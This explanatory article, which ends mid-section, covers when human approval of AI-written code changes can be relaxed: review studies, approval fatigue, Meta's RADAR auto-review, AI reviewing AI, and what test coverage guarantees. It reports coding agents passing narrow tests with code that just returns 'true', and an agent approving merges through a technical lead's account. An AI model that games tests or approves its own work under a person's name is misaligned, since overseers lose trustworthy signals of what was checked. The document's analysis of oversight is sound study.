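# Human approval or autonomous operation for AI that changes running software: when oversight can be relaxed, and what tests can guarantee

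## How an AI-written change reaches running software, and where a person can intervene

Automated program repair uses software to find and fix faults in other software. Researchers have worked on it since the 2000s, and AI agents (programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task with tools such as an editor and a terminal) now do a growing share of it. An agent can start from a crash report, work out the cause, write a change to the code, test it and, if its operators allow, put the result into service. Many organisations require human approval before that last step, so a change cannot proceed until a person accepts it. Under autonomous operation, the system merges and releases changes without a person accepting each one. There are several arrangements between the two, and choosing one requires some knowledge of how a change gets from the first sign of a fault to the program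 that customers use.

### One fault, from detection to release

A very small program can show the steps. *Automatically Finding Patches Using Genetic Programming* (Weimer, Nguyen and colleagues, 2009) uses a few lines of C that compute the greatest common divisor of two numbers. Given 0 and 55, the program prints the right answer, 55, and then loops forever.

Detection means finding an input that reproduces a failure in the program. The input may come from a user's complaint, an alarm on a live system, or fuzzing, which feeds the program huge numbers of generated inputs and records the crashes. A person can stop the process here by deciding that the behaviour is intended or that the fault is not worth repairing.

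Once somebody writes the failure down as "on 0 and 55, print 55 and stop", it becomes a test, a piece of code that runs the program on a chosen input and checks the outcome. A test oracle is whatever determines the right outcome. Here the oracle is the number 55, which a person had to supply. Fuzzing uses an oracle that takes much less work to supply, the rule that a program should not crash, so it can run day and night without anyone knowing the right answers. However, a program can satisfy that rule and still print nonsense.

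The next step takes the program, the failing test and some tests that already pass, and produces a short list of suspect lines. Weimer and colleagues recorded which lines each test executed. The failing run went through one short block that a successful run skipped, so their system concentrated its search there. Real faults are often harder to locate. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a crash report that pointed to a write past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of XML elements while reading a file. An engineer who knows the code could correct a wrong diagnosis at this point, though none of the repair systems described below waits for an engineer to do so.

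The system uses the suspect lines and the code around them to write a patch, which is a change to a program's code, usually to repair a fault. In the example, the patch is one line that makes the program exit after printing. An engineer could edit or discard the patch immediately, but most would want to see test results first.

Testing runs the patched program and reports which tests pass and which fail. The test that exposed the fault should now pass, and so should the regression tests, which check that existing behaviour has not changed by mistake. Weimer and colleagues show why both are needed with a patch to a program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers. The patch replaces the algorithm with code that prints the second number and exits. It passes the test that exposed the fault, because it correctly prints 55 for 0 and 55. But it prints 1029 for 1071 and 1029, where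 the answer is 21, so a single regression test is enough to expose it.

A *plausible* patch passes the tests used to judge it. A *correct* patch makes the program do what is required, including in cases no test covers. Adding tests makes it more likely that a plausible patch is correct, but doesn't guarantee it. For example, a program that printed 21 whenever the first number was not zero would pass both tests above. Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair* that one can always construct a program that meets a partial specification but fails the full, unwritten one. In practice, many plausible patches from AI systems turn out to be wrong. A person can stop a patch at this stage by checking it against what the program is meant to do, or by asking for a test that nobody had thought to write.

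Merging adds the patch to the main version of the code, usually through a pull request, which is a proposed change submitted for checking. On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, a pull request is a page that holds the changed lines, a description, the test results and a discussion. *AIDev* (2026), a study of coding agents on GitHub, describes a typical pull request. GitHub's Copilot agent receives a description of a problem, writes a patch and opens the pull request. A human reviewer then comments, and the agent replies with a further change. Human approval usually happens at this step because the platform can enforce it by refusing to merge until an account other than the author's has approved.

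Release turns merged code into running code. Some teams start each release by hand, which gives a person one more chance to stop the change. If the merge triggers the release automatically, approving the pull request is the last human decision before the change reaches users. A canary release sends a small share of traffic to the new version and compares it with the old one before full release. Monitoring of error rates, crash reports and complaints then informs the decision to keep the new version or roll back to the previous one. A person who intervenes at this stage can shorten the harm but is too late to prevent all of it.

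### Source code, configuration and running programs

Configuration changes follow a looser version of the path described above for source code. Timeouts, feature switches and access rules are settings that a program reads, and a new value can take effect without rebuilding the program. Infrastructure now often works the same way. Engineers describe servers, networks and permissions in files, and a tool sets them up from those files. Such changes can also go through pull requests, but a program's own tests tend to run in a test environment, so they may never check the settings that matter in the live one.

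Agents already write many infrastructure changes. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compares about 38,600 infrastructure pull requests from agents with about 199,000 from people. Maintainers merged agents' requests less often than people's in the same repository. After adjustment for size, tool and month, the gap was 10.4 percentage points where the agent's involvement was disclosed and 4.0 points where it was not.

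A system can also patch a program while it runs, changing the instructions in memory but not the source code. This involves no pull request or merge, so it skips the step at which most organisations have a person review changes. People can oversee such a patch only by setting rules beforehand or by watching the program afterwards.

### Degrees of oversight

A useful way to tell the possible arrangements apart is to ask what happens to a patch when nobody does anything.

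If a person must approve every change, the patch waits for that approval. If only some risk classes need approval, whether the patch waits depends on its class. A risk class is a group of changes that share an approval rule because their possible harm is similar, so a team might hold anything that touches payments and let corrections to help pages through. Assembled's *Code review bottlenecks* describes such a scheme at a company that sells customer-support software, where an automated reviewer approves low-risk pull requests and generally leaves the large ones to people. Vercel, a web-hosting company, also merges some changes automatically. With a veto window, the patch ships after a set time, perhaps a day, unless somebody objects, so the protection depends on how likely it is that somebody is looking. With review after release, people read changes that are already in service and can only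 order them undone. With no review, monitoring has to catch every problem.

These terms describe rules, which do not determine how carefully anyone reads a change. An organisation can also use different degrees of oversight at different stages of the pipeline, such as letting an agent merge freely but requiring a person to approve the release.

### Earlier repair systems

The divisor program was used to introduce GenProg, which showed that automated repair could work on ordinary software. GenProg keeps a population of variants of the faulty program and changes them at random by deleting statements, swapping them, or copying them in from elsewhere in the program. It favours the variants that pass more tests and stops when one passes them all. In the 2009 experiments it repaired ten C programs totalling 63,000 lines, in under 200 seconds on average. *A Systematic Study of Automated Program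 Repair*, by Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, reported in 2012 that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs for about $8 each. Le Goues and colleagues recall that GenProg's inventors first pictured the patches as suggestions to developers. In 2012 they also tried a web server that would pause on a suspicious input, repair itself and carry on with nobody involved. One concern was a repair that closed a security hole by disabling part of a text-replacement function. On 12,000 historical requests, the share of responses that differed by even one byte was statistically indistinguishable from zero. They concluded that deleting functionality may be acceptable when the vulnerability is severe and no operator is available, which is a narrower claim than that the patch was correct.

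Two later systems differed on whether a person had to approve a patch. *Automatically Patching Errors in Deployed Software*, by Perkins, Kim and colleagues, presented ClearView in 2009. ClearView patched running Windows programs without source code, a restart or a human. It learned conditions that always held in normal runs. When a monitor caught a failure, it tried patches that forced a broken condition to hold again, then kept watching and dropped any patch that did not help or caused crashes. Hired attackers wrote ten exploits against a protected Firefox browser. ClearView blocked all ten and patched seven unaided, on average within about five minutes of the first attack, according to Live Science's *Computers Get Self-Healing Software*. At the time, maintainers took 28 days on average to distribute a fix for such errors. SapFix, which Facebook announced in 2018, worked on crashes that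 automated testing had found in the company's Android apps. It undid the change that caused the crash, applied a template drawn from engineers' past fixes or tried small mutations, and checked that the result compiled, stopped the crash and caused no new ones. It then sent the patch to an engineer, because by design it could not deploy a fix on its own. The two approaches differ less than they appear to, because ClearView's patches were removable and acted only when a learned condition failed, whereas SapFix's became a permanent part of code that ran on millions of devices.

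### Present practice

CodeMender, a Google DeepMind agent that repairs security faults, still depends on human review. When Popa and Flynn introduced it in October 2025, open-source projects had accepted 72 of its fixes, and human researchers reviewed every patch before submission. In the version that Google opened to customers on 21 July 2026, developers manually review and approve each patch before any code enters the repository, according to Gerstenhaber and Viernickel (2026), in *Now in preview*.

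A week later, Google connected CodeMender to OSS-Fuzz, its free fuzzing service for open-source projects. When OSS-Fuzz finds a memory-safety fault in a C or C++ project, it sends the crash details and relevant source code to CodeMender, which looks for the root cause and writes a patch. The pipeline then checks in an isolated environment that the patch compiles, stops the crash and breaks no functionality tests. Google engineers review the patches that pass. Kilian and Ingram (2026) call this review "a temporary measure during this beta phase" in *From Finding to Fixing*. Projects can opt out.

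Google's engineers decide whether a project's maintainers see the patch, and the maintainers decide whether to merge it. Only the engineers' review is temporary. Without it, the pipeline would still not be autonomous, but a maintainer would be the first person to read the patch, and Kilian and Ingram themselves describe maintainers as overwhelmed with AI submissions.

Outside security repair, many agent-written changes already merge without a second person reviewing them. Amplifying's *Agent Trends* (2026) found that about 21% of the public pull requests it sampled up to the end of October 2026 carried the mark of an AI agent. Amplifying's *Autonomy* (2026) examined 268 merged agent pull requests from 16 July to 14 August and found that 54.5% had no human reviewer.

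That percentage comes from a sample of at most 120 merged pull requests per agent, all from public repositories, narrowed to repositories that an organisation owns or that at least ten users have starred. A reviewer counts only if they are neither a bot nor the author, as Amplifying's *Methodology* explains. With 268 pull requests, the margin of sampling error is about six percentage points either way. The figure does not estimate the rate for agents' work as a whole, because the cap is the same for Claude Code, which opens hundreds of thousands of public pull requests a week, as for Devin, which opens several thousand. The share reviewed ranges from 79.5% for GitHub Copilot to 13.3% for ZCode. In an earlier period, from 7 May to 5 June, Amplifying found that 44.3% of 230 pull requests were unreviewed. ZCode was not yet in that table, so some of the rise may come from a change in the mix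 of agents.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share of merged agent pull requests with no human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to roughly 12% by February 2026, slightly below the human rate of about 14%. These figures count review by the developer who invoked the agent as human review. Averaged across projects over the whole period, 34.5% of agents' merged pull requests had no human review and a further 40.1% were reviewed only by that developer, so about a quarter had an independent reviewer. For people's own pull requests, the share with an independent reviewer was a little under half. The alternative to an unreviewed AI patch is therefore quite often an unreviewed human one, and whether oversight of agents is growing or shrinking depends largely on whether review by the developer who made the request is counted.

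Platform records can understate or overstate human involvement. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 57.63% of the reviewed agent pull requests in its sample had reviews from AI agents alone, but it cautions that a maintainer may read a change and leave no trace. *Collaborator or Assistant?* (2026) found an agent or bot recorded as approver on only 54 merged agent pull requests, 0.24% of the total, and in 33 of those a person had finished reviewing before a bot carried out the merge. Yet an approval under a person's name is weak evidence that the person decided anything. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) found that 71 of 263 merges at one financial-technology startup were approved only by an agent using the technical lead's account.

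## What human approval catches and what waiting for it costs

Requiring a person to approve every change provides some protection but causes some delay. The protection depends on who reads the change and how closely. How much the delay matters depends mostly on what the change is for. Engineers, researchers and standards bodies have taken public positions on this requirement, and they disagree sharply.

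### Who wants a person to read the code

OWASP, a foundation that publishes software security guidance, and Debian, a volunteer-run version of the Linux operating system, require human review of every pull request. Their guidelines cite security and the need for a responsible human as reasons, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026).

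The AI team at StrongDM, a company that makes access-control software, has the opposite rule: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." According to *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (McCarthy, 2026), ordinary tests were not enough because the team's agents passed narrow ones with code that simply returned "true". So the team writes scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to accomplish, and often stores them outside the codebase. It runs thousands of scenarios an hour against imitations of services such as Slack and Google Drive, and uses a language model to judge what fraction of the runs would satisfy the user.

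In *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, Willison (2026), a software developer, describes visiting the three-person team in October 2025. Willison admired the imitation services but thought security software was the last thing anyone should expect to be built from unreviewed AI code. The account is good evidence that a small team can build working software this way, but McCarthy gives no defect or incident figures, so it doesn't show how often that software is wrong.

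*Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes an OpenAI team that allows human review of agents' code but doesn't require it. Over five months, agents wrote about a million lines of code for one product, and the team merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Lopopolo argues that when agents produce changes much faster than people can read them, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive." He adds that the same policy would be irresponsible in a slower environment and that it depends heavily on how the team built its repository. It also depends on the product, an internal beta with hundreds of users inside OpenAI and some outside testers. A bad change there mostly inconveniences colleagues and is easier to put right than an error in a payroll system.

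The most ambitious academic case against mandatory review is *The End of Code Review* (Monperrus, 2026), which argues that agents can serve every purpose of review at lower cost. On this view, having agents write code and people approve it is a dead end, because people can neither check such code properly nor keep up with it. But Monperrus would still require human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and code for which a named person is legally responsible. That position is far from StrongDM's rule and quite close to *Beyond Code Generation* (2026), which proposes independent analysis, tests, an owner's review and a canary release for a high-risk change, and far less for a documentation fix. *Harness Engineering*, an article on the software writer Martin Fowler's site, likewise recommends directing human input to where it matters most, without necessarily eliminating it.

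Much of the argument is about which changes should need human approval. That depends on what human review achieves, which researchers were studying well before AI agents wrote code.

### What reviewers find

Bacchelli and Bird compared what Microsoft's developers wanted from code review with what they got in *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review* (2013). Finding defects was the top motivation for 44% of the 873 programmers and testers who answered their survey. But of 570 comments from 200 randomly chosen review discussions, only 78 (14%) concerned defects, while 165 suggested improvements to code that already worked, such as making it more readable or removing unused parts.

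*Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that another Microsoft study, by Czerwonka and colleagues, similarly found that 15% of reviewers' comments pointed to possible defects. About 1% of comments address security, according to *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024). Bacchelli and Bird's sample had five security comments out of 570.

These percentages describe what reviewers comment on, not what share of defects they catch. A reviewer who leaves seven comments, one of them about a defect, may have found the only defect in the change or missed nine others. To measure detection, researchers would need to know how many defects the code contained, for instance by planting some. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only discussions with at least two comments, which excludes approvals given without comment.

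Of the 78 comments on defects, 65 concerned logical slips, such as a wrong condition, and six concerned high-level problems. Some interviewees admitted that they look for obvious bugs when they review code outside their own area. Survey respondents ranked finding defects as the purpose that demands the most understanding of a change. Unfamiliar files take longer to review, according to 91% of them, and 82% said that reviewers who know the files give different feedback, usually deeper. A rule that accepts any colleague's approval is therefore weaker than one that requires approval from someone who knows the code.

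Larger changes are also harder to understand, though the evidence that reviewers miss more in them is indirect. In *Modern Code Review*, Sadowski, Söderberg and colleagues (2018) examined logs of about nine million reviewed changes at Google, where every change to the main repository goes through review. They describe a light process with one reviewer, a median change of 24 lines and a median review time of less than four hours. Google's experience supports reviewing changes that a person can take in at one sitting, but it is little evidence about reviewing an agent's pull request of 2,000 lines.

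Code review serves purposes that a count of defects doesn't measure. One of Google's first employees told Sadowski and colleagues that the company introduced review mainly to force developers to write code that other developers could understand. Bacchelli and Bird's respondents also valued review for spreading knowledge, keeping a team aware of changes and making sure that more than one person knew each part of the program. Some managers wanted it to prevent anyone from changing the code "secretly".

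Some of these benefits shrink when an agent writes the change. A developer who expects a colleague to read a change has a reason to write it clearly, and will remember the colleague's advice next time. Among Newman and colleagues' respondents, 62% said that review now feels less like mentoring, and 19% disagreed. They were almost evenly split, 43% to 38%, on whether review had become less useful for maintaining their own understanding of the code. One interviewee hesitated to let a review agent run unattended because reading changes was the main way to find out what was happening in the product. An organisation that stops reading changes needs another way to ensure that people can take over when the agents fail.

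Human approval can also provide accountability, even when the approver finds no defects. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) objects that StrongDM's practice inverts how we assign responsibility for what software does, and that existing regulation is unprepared for it. When a person approves a change, customers and courts have someone to ask about it, though they will learn little if the approver never understood the change.

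### Reading what an agent wrote

Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and then surveyed 2,590 there in July and August 2026. The table lists some of the problems reviewers reported. Its last two columns compare the present with the time before AI-assisted coding.

| Problem | At least half the time | More often than before | Less often than before |
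|---|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 47% | 60% | 13% |
| Pressure to review faster | 41% | 42% | 13% |
| Review less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 35% | 47% | 19% |
| The code was subtly incorrect | 27% | 40% | 26% |
| The author could not explain the change | 24% | 49% | 26% |

These are recollections from one company, and about 9% of the people invited gave usable answers. The answers are also mixed. Respondents said pull request descriptions lack needed context less often than before, and they saw no clear change in how often pull requests lack evidence of testing.

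The interviews illustrate what "subtly incorrect" means. One developer described an AI-written change that fixed the intended problem but would have broken how nearly everyone views their mail. The team noticed only after merging it. Another explained that reviewers used to read less closely when they knew the author usually wrote working code. Now they often can't tell how much of a change its author has looked at, so every pull request needs the scrutiny they would give an intern's.

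Reviewers have adapted by asking different questions. In the survey, 71% said their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they spend more effort checking that a change addresses the right problem. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 119 reviewers of AI-written pull requests, 59.5% of the respondents, described asking for things like a human rationale, disclosure of AI use and a clear human owner before they start reviewing. This may be a sensible use of people, because tests can only check decisions that somebody has already made. Whether a crash should end in an error message or a silent retry, for example, depends on what the program is for. But a reviewer who spends the available time on intent has less left to find coding errors, such as a wrong condition.

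Public records suggest that people are also reading less. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open repositories belonging to AI developers and other organisations with notable AI projects. Human review became rarer as signs of AI automation increased, and reviewers left fewer comments per thousand lines. Among contributors the study classes as fleet operators, the share of pull requests with a formal human review fell below 30%. The gap in review between AI-written and other pull requests disappeared once the analysis weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very prolific contributors produced much of it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* found that even when people do take part, they often steer the agent without separately evaluating the result.

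### Automation bias and approval fatigue

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than the evidence warrants, and in particular to stop looking for errors once the machine reports success. Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that builds up as a reviewer answers many requests, nearly all of them harmless. Automation bias can affect even a rested reviewer on the day's first pull request.

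Coding agents create good conditions for both, because their changes tend to arrive as tidy code with a confident explanation and passing tests. *The Rollback Is the Product*, by the software blogger paddo (2026), cites a survey of 200 engineering leaders by the monitoring company New Relic. In the survey, 94% rated AI-generated code as better than human-written code at the moment of review, and 78% reported more production incidents traceable to it. Automation bias would produce that combination, but so would an increase in the amount of AI-written code. As paddo notes, the survey doesn't link reviewed changes to their later failures.

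Reviewers report fatigue directly. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 56% said review drains them more than it used to, and 24% disagreed. More than half said they had less patience and focus for it. One interviewee said that authors "want an approval, they don't want a review". TechRadar's *Why "I approve" can become the most dangerous button in enterprise AI*, an opinion piece by an executive at a networking company, concludes that people should judge outcomes instead of approving each action. That works for actions that somebody can undo, but if an AI deletes a database, judging the outcome comes too late to prevent the loss.

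The problem is worse for permission requests. Many coding agents stop during a task to ask whether they may run a command or edit a file, and a long task can produce dozens of requests. A high acceptance rate does not by itself show that people have stopped reading them. Suppose 97 of 100 requests are harmless. A careful person accepts 97 and a person who clicks without looking accepts all 100, so they differ on only three requests. An organisation could check whether its approvers are reading requests by planting a few that should be refused.

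Monperrus goes further and asserts that reviews of agent-written code become rubber stamps in practice, citing work by Czerwonka and colleagues at Microsoft that predates coding agents. Newman and colleagues' results support a weaker claim, that about a third of reviewers often review less thoroughly than they would like.

### How far one reader's verdict can be trusted

*On Reliability of Patch Correctness Assessment* (Le, Bao and colleagues, 2018) tested how well professional developers judge machine-made patches. The study used 189 patches that eight repair tools had written for real Java programs, and recruited 35 developers with an average of 3.5 years' experience. Five developers judged each patch. They saw it beside the fix that the project's own developers had written, along with the source code and the failing tests, and answered "yes", "no" or "I don't know" when asked whether the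 two behaved the same way.

All five developers had the right answer on the screen, and they gave the same verdict on 118 patches, or 62%. Much of the disagreement came from developers who said they didn't know. Without those answers, the remaining developers agreed on 155 patches, and at least three of the five gave the same verdict on 187.

The published counts allow a rough estimate of how often a single approver would pass a wrong patch. Five judges assessed each patch, and the majority judged 152 patches incorrect. On 20 of those, one or two judges called the patch correct. If the majority was right, that makes between 20 and 40 mistaken approvals in 760 judgments, or roughly 3% to 5%. Judges rejected correct patches at a higher rate. The majority judged 35 patches correct, and on 12 of those, one or two judges called the patch incorrect, which is between 7% and 14% of the 175 judgments.

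These rates are encouraging, but they don't carry over to ordinary review, where a reviewer normally has no correct fix to compare against and would have to solve the problem again to produce one. However, each developer in the study judged about 27 patches in up to an hour, or about two minutes each at most, and an engineer who knows the program and takes longer might do better. A second look also helped. Le and colleagues asked 11 developers who had disagreed with the majority to revisit a patch, without saying why. Eight replied, and five of them changed their answer to match the majority.

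In the same study, two tools available at the time generated extra tests, using the developers' own fix as the standard for correct behaviour. Together, these tests exposed 51 incorrect patches, about a third of those that the majority of human judges rejected. One patch that researchers had earlier wrongly labelled correct failed a generated test, and the majority of the new judges rejected it too.

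Review may still be necessary even if it finds few bugs. Counting comments gives a misspelt variable name the same weight as a change that exposes every customer's records, yet stopping one disastrous change could justify a year spent reviewing harmless ones. Monperrus's main evidence for the alternative to review is that agents resolve more than 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real GitHub issues. But SWE-bench scores patches by running tests. The figure therefore counts plausible patches, including any that pass the tests but are wrong, so it can't show that human review of those patches is redundant.

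The case for review depends on the reviewer being alert when a disastrous change arrives. We can't assume that, because fatigue and automation bias most affect people who have approved harmless changes for a year. If the reviewer isn't alert, requiring approval delays changes without preventing the disaster. This is a good reason to ask for fewer approvals, each on a change that is more likely to deserve a refusal.

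### The cost of waiting

Delaying a security repair is worse than delaying a feature, because users stay exposed until the repair arrives, whereas a late feature only makes them wait longer for something they never had. The exposure gets much worse once attackers know about the fault. ClearView patched running programs within minutes, while maintainers took weeks to distribute a fix, though review was only part of those weeks. In open-source projects, review can itself alert attackers to the fault, because they can read the proposed patch.

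An organisation can review urgent repairs first, so the average wait for review may be a poor guide to the wait for a security fix. Prioritising stops helping when too many changes are urgent. Suppose a tool finds and repairs 50 serious faults a week, but reviewers can properly read only 40 of the repairs. The backlog grows by ten a week. After a year it stands at 520, and a new repair that takes its turn waits 13 weeks. Generating code faster would not shorten the backlog, and finding more faults would lengthen it.

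Some large organisations are already in this position. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of diffs (Meta's name for proposed changes) per developer rose 51% in a year, and the number of lines in each human-landed diff rose 106%. Together, these mean roughly three times as much code per developer to read. The share of changes reviewed within 24 hours fell, and some large groups had thousands waiting.

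Authors spend time on review too. According to a Google figure cited in *Beyond Code Generation*, an author spends about 60 minutes actively working on each change between sending it for review and submitting it. Lopopolo's team merged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day. At Google's rate, each engineer would have spent about three and a half hours a day answering reviewers, not including the reviewers' time.

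However, companies can partly control how long review takes. Monperrus says useful feedback routinely takes more than a day, but at Google, where changes were small and had one reviewer, the median time for a complete review was under four hours. A company whose reviews take three days could look at the size of its pull requests before concluding that human reviewers are too slow.

Volunteer maintainers of open-source software have less room to reorganise. Kilian and Ingram write that many in the community have received large volumes of AI-generated patches that took more effort to triage and review than they were worth. Many developers have responded with policies on AI contributions, and Google's service withholds its patches from projects that restrict AI code. Without such limits, maintainers have to review changes they never asked for. Merging automatically would spare them the reading,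 but it would leave them responsible for code that nobody on the project had read. Having the sender check the change first would help them more. Similarly, the strategies that developers in Newman and colleagues' study rated most helpful included those that moved review work to authors and tools before a colleague saw the change.

### Approval for risky changes only

Meta uses a system called RADAR at scale to let some changes merge without a human reviewer. An agent's change must pass several checks in turn. Fixed rules exclude certain kinds of code, including anything covered by financial-reporting law. A statistical model then estimates how likely the change is to cause an incident. Finally, a language model reads the code and must find only safe kinds of change, such as the removal of unused code, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. A change that fails any check goes to a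 person, and one that passes them all merges after a period in which it can be vetoed.

By the time of the paper RADAR had reviewed more than 535,000 changes and merged more than 331,000. Engineers later reverted RADAR-reviewed changes at a third of the rate for other changes, and the rate of production incidents was one-fiftieth. Adams and colleagues also report that the median time a change spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. (Their other figure for speed, a reduction of "over 330%" in the time to close a change, is arithmetically impossible.)

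RADAR's low incident rate may reflect its selection of changes that seemed safe rather than the quality of automatic review. Adams and colleagues say that the comparison is not a causal estimate, and their description of the risk model shows how large the effect of selection alone can be. In their example, the model flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. An unflagged change would then be between 13 and 14 times less likely to cause an incident than a flagged one, whoever reviews them. A fair test would take changes that RADAR is willing to approve, send a random half to people and compare the outcomes.

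In the same example, if the model catches 60% of the changes that cause incidents, it fails to flag the other 40%. A disastrous change that looks routine would go to the automatic path, where no reviewer could stop it. RADAR's other checks exist partly to catch such changes.

According to a footnote, domain experts reviewed all the incidents and deemed none to have been "detected by a human reviewer". This could mean that a reviewer would not have caught the faults. If so, it is important evidence that human approval adds little for this class of change, although it is a judgment made in hindsight by people at the company that built the system. It could also mean only that no reviewer did catch the faults, which is true of nearly every incident that reaches production.

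Meta's results are reasonable evidence that a large company can stop requiring approval for a carefully chosen class of changes without a visible rise in harm. They don't extend to the changes RADAR screened out. A typical security repair changes only a few lines, but it alters how a program behaves, so it is less like removing unused code than its size suggests.

### An AI reviewer for an AI author

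RADAR, StrongDM's scenarios and Monperrus's proposal all replace a human judge with a language model. *Beyond Code Generation* calls this a recursive assurance problem, because if one model writes the change and another approves it, it is unclear what independent evidence remains.

A made-up example shows why it matters whether a reviewer's errors are independent of the author's. Suppose an agent writes a wrong patch 10% of the time, and an AI reviewer misses 20% of wrong patches in general. If the two fail independently, 2% of the agent's patches are both wrong and approved. But if the reviewer resembles the author, tends to be misled by the same things, and misses 60% of this author's mistakes, the figure is 6%. The figure depends on how often the reviewer misses this author's errors, which can't be read from its score on a general collection of bugs because that score would be the same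 in both cases.

Adding more reviewers doesn't necessarily solve this. If three reviewers each miss 20% of wrong patches and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss the same patch less than 1% of the time. But if the 20% are faults that every model in their family overlooks, three reviewers miss as many as one. Monperrus acknowledges that an author and a reviewer from the same model family may have correlated blind spots, and that a model may approve a patch without signaling doubt where an unsure person would mention it. The proposed remedies are to require agreement among several agents, perhaps built on different models, and to train reviewers to abstain when they are uncertain. Both are sensible, but how well they work depends on how much the models' mistakes differ.

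Public data can't yet show whether AI reviewers miss the same defects as the AI agents whose code they review. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) collected a large set of pull requests that one AI agent wrote and another AI system reviewed, but the data don't identify the underlying models or which changes were defective. The study warns that related models, training sources, prompts or tools could all produce shared failures, and that language models may favour work that resembles their own.

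Human reviewers aren't fully independent either. A person who reads the agent's explanation before the code may adopt its mistaken account of the fault, and both rely on the same passing tests. Any reviewer, human or AI, is likely to be more independent if it reads the original crash report and the requirement first, and decides what the right fix is before seeing the author's. It also helps to give the reviewer an easier question. A model that only has to decide whether a change removes unused code can be useful even if it shares the author's misunderstanding of the business rules, provided that everything else goes to somebody who understands them.

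AI review also hasn't yet removed the bottleneck. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 78% said that AI had improved the quality of their reviews and 68% that it had made them faster. Yet people who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume than those who didn't, perhaps because overloaded reviewers are more likely to turn to it.

*AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* proposes an experiment that would settle much of this. Researchers would plant known faults and vulnerabilities in realistic pull requests, then compare how many an AI reviewer catches when it runs on the same model as the coding agent, a related model or an independent one. An organisation could run a small version on its own code and give some of the same pull requests to its human approvers. The best faults to plant would be ones the coding agent has made before, since those are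 the kind the reviewer will have to catch.

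## What a coverage figure measures and what it leaves out

A team that stops reading every change depends more on its tests. The figure it is most likely to have about them is coverage, the share of a program's statements, branches or other parts that the tests execute. A tool calculates coverage by recording which parts run during the tests. Coverage is easy to measure and to use in a simple rule, such as refusing any change that takes it below 90%. It matters because a test can't find a fault in code it never runs. But coverage includes every line the tests run, even if no test checks that the line did the right thing.

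Suppose a library charges a $5 late fee from day 30 after a book's due date. Its program works like this:

```
fee = 0
if days_late > 30:
    fee = 5
return fee
```

Suppose a library charges a $5 fee for books that are 30 or more days late, but its program mistakenly charges the fee only after more than 30 days. One test checks that the fee is $0 for a book 10 days late, and another checks that it is $5 for a book 40 days late. Both tests pass, and together they execute every line and both outcomes of the condition, so coverage is 100% even though the program charges nothing for a book exactly 30 days late.

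### Stricter kinds of coverage

Statement coverage is the share of statements that run. The test at day 40 runs all of them by itself, so the library could reach 100% without testing a borrower who owes nothing. Branch coverage, which aviation engineers call decision coverage, also requires each decision to come out both true and false, so the library needs the test at day 10 too.

Other criteria matter when a decision has several parts. Suppose the library exempts some members, so the fee applies only if the book is more than 30 days late and the borrower is not exempt. Each part is a condition, and together they form the decision. Condition coverage requires each condition to be true in at least one test and false in at least one. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome on its own.

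*A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) compares these criteria by which wrong programs each would let through. The table makes the same comparison for the library.

| Criterion | Tests that satisfy it | A wrong program that passes them |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | Day 40, not exempt | Charges everyone |
| Branch | Day 40, not exempt; day 10, not exempt | Ignores exemptions |
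| Condition | Day 40, exempt; day 10, not exempt | Never charges anyone |
| Condition and branch together | Day 40, not exempt; day 10, exempt | Ignores exemptions |
| MC/DC | Day 40, not exempt; day 40, exempt; day 10, not exempt | Starts charging on day 31 |

Full MC/DC implies full condition and branch coverage, and full branch coverage implies full statement coverage. Full condition coverage does not imply full branch or statement coverage. For example, the tests in the condition coverage row never run the line that sets the fee.

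Testing every combination of conditions is more thorough than MC/DC, but the number of tests grows quickly. A decision with *n* independent conditions has 2ⁿ combinations, while MC/DC generally needs at least *n* + 1 tests. For 36 conditions, that is about 69 billion tests, compared with a minimum of 37 for MC/DC. At 100 tests a second, running all 69 billion would take nearly 22 years.

Path coverage is the share of routes through a program, from start to finish, that the tests follow. Full path coverage implies full branch coverage, but full branch coverage doesn't imply full path coverage. For example, two "if" statements in a row have four routes through them, but two tests can cover all the branches, one with both conditions true and one with both false. Full path coverage also doesn't imply full condition coverage, because two tests can follow both routes through the library's program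 without testing exemptions.

Loops make full path coverage impossible for most programs. If a borrower returns a pile of books and the program works out the fee for each one, every book doubles the number of paths. With a limit of 20 books there are about 2.1 million paths, counting those for smaller piles. With no limit there are infinitely many, so no finite set of tests can cover them all. Some paths can never run because they require contradictory conditions, and no general method can identify all of these. Tools that report path coverage therefore count a restricted set of paths, such as those within one function that never repeat a loop.

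A stricter coverage criterion would not have exposed the error in the library's original program. The program has one condition and two paths, so the tests at days 10 and 40 already give it full statement, branch, condition, MC/DC and path coverage. They miss the error on day 30 because none of these criteria requires a test at the boundary.

### Code that runs unchecked

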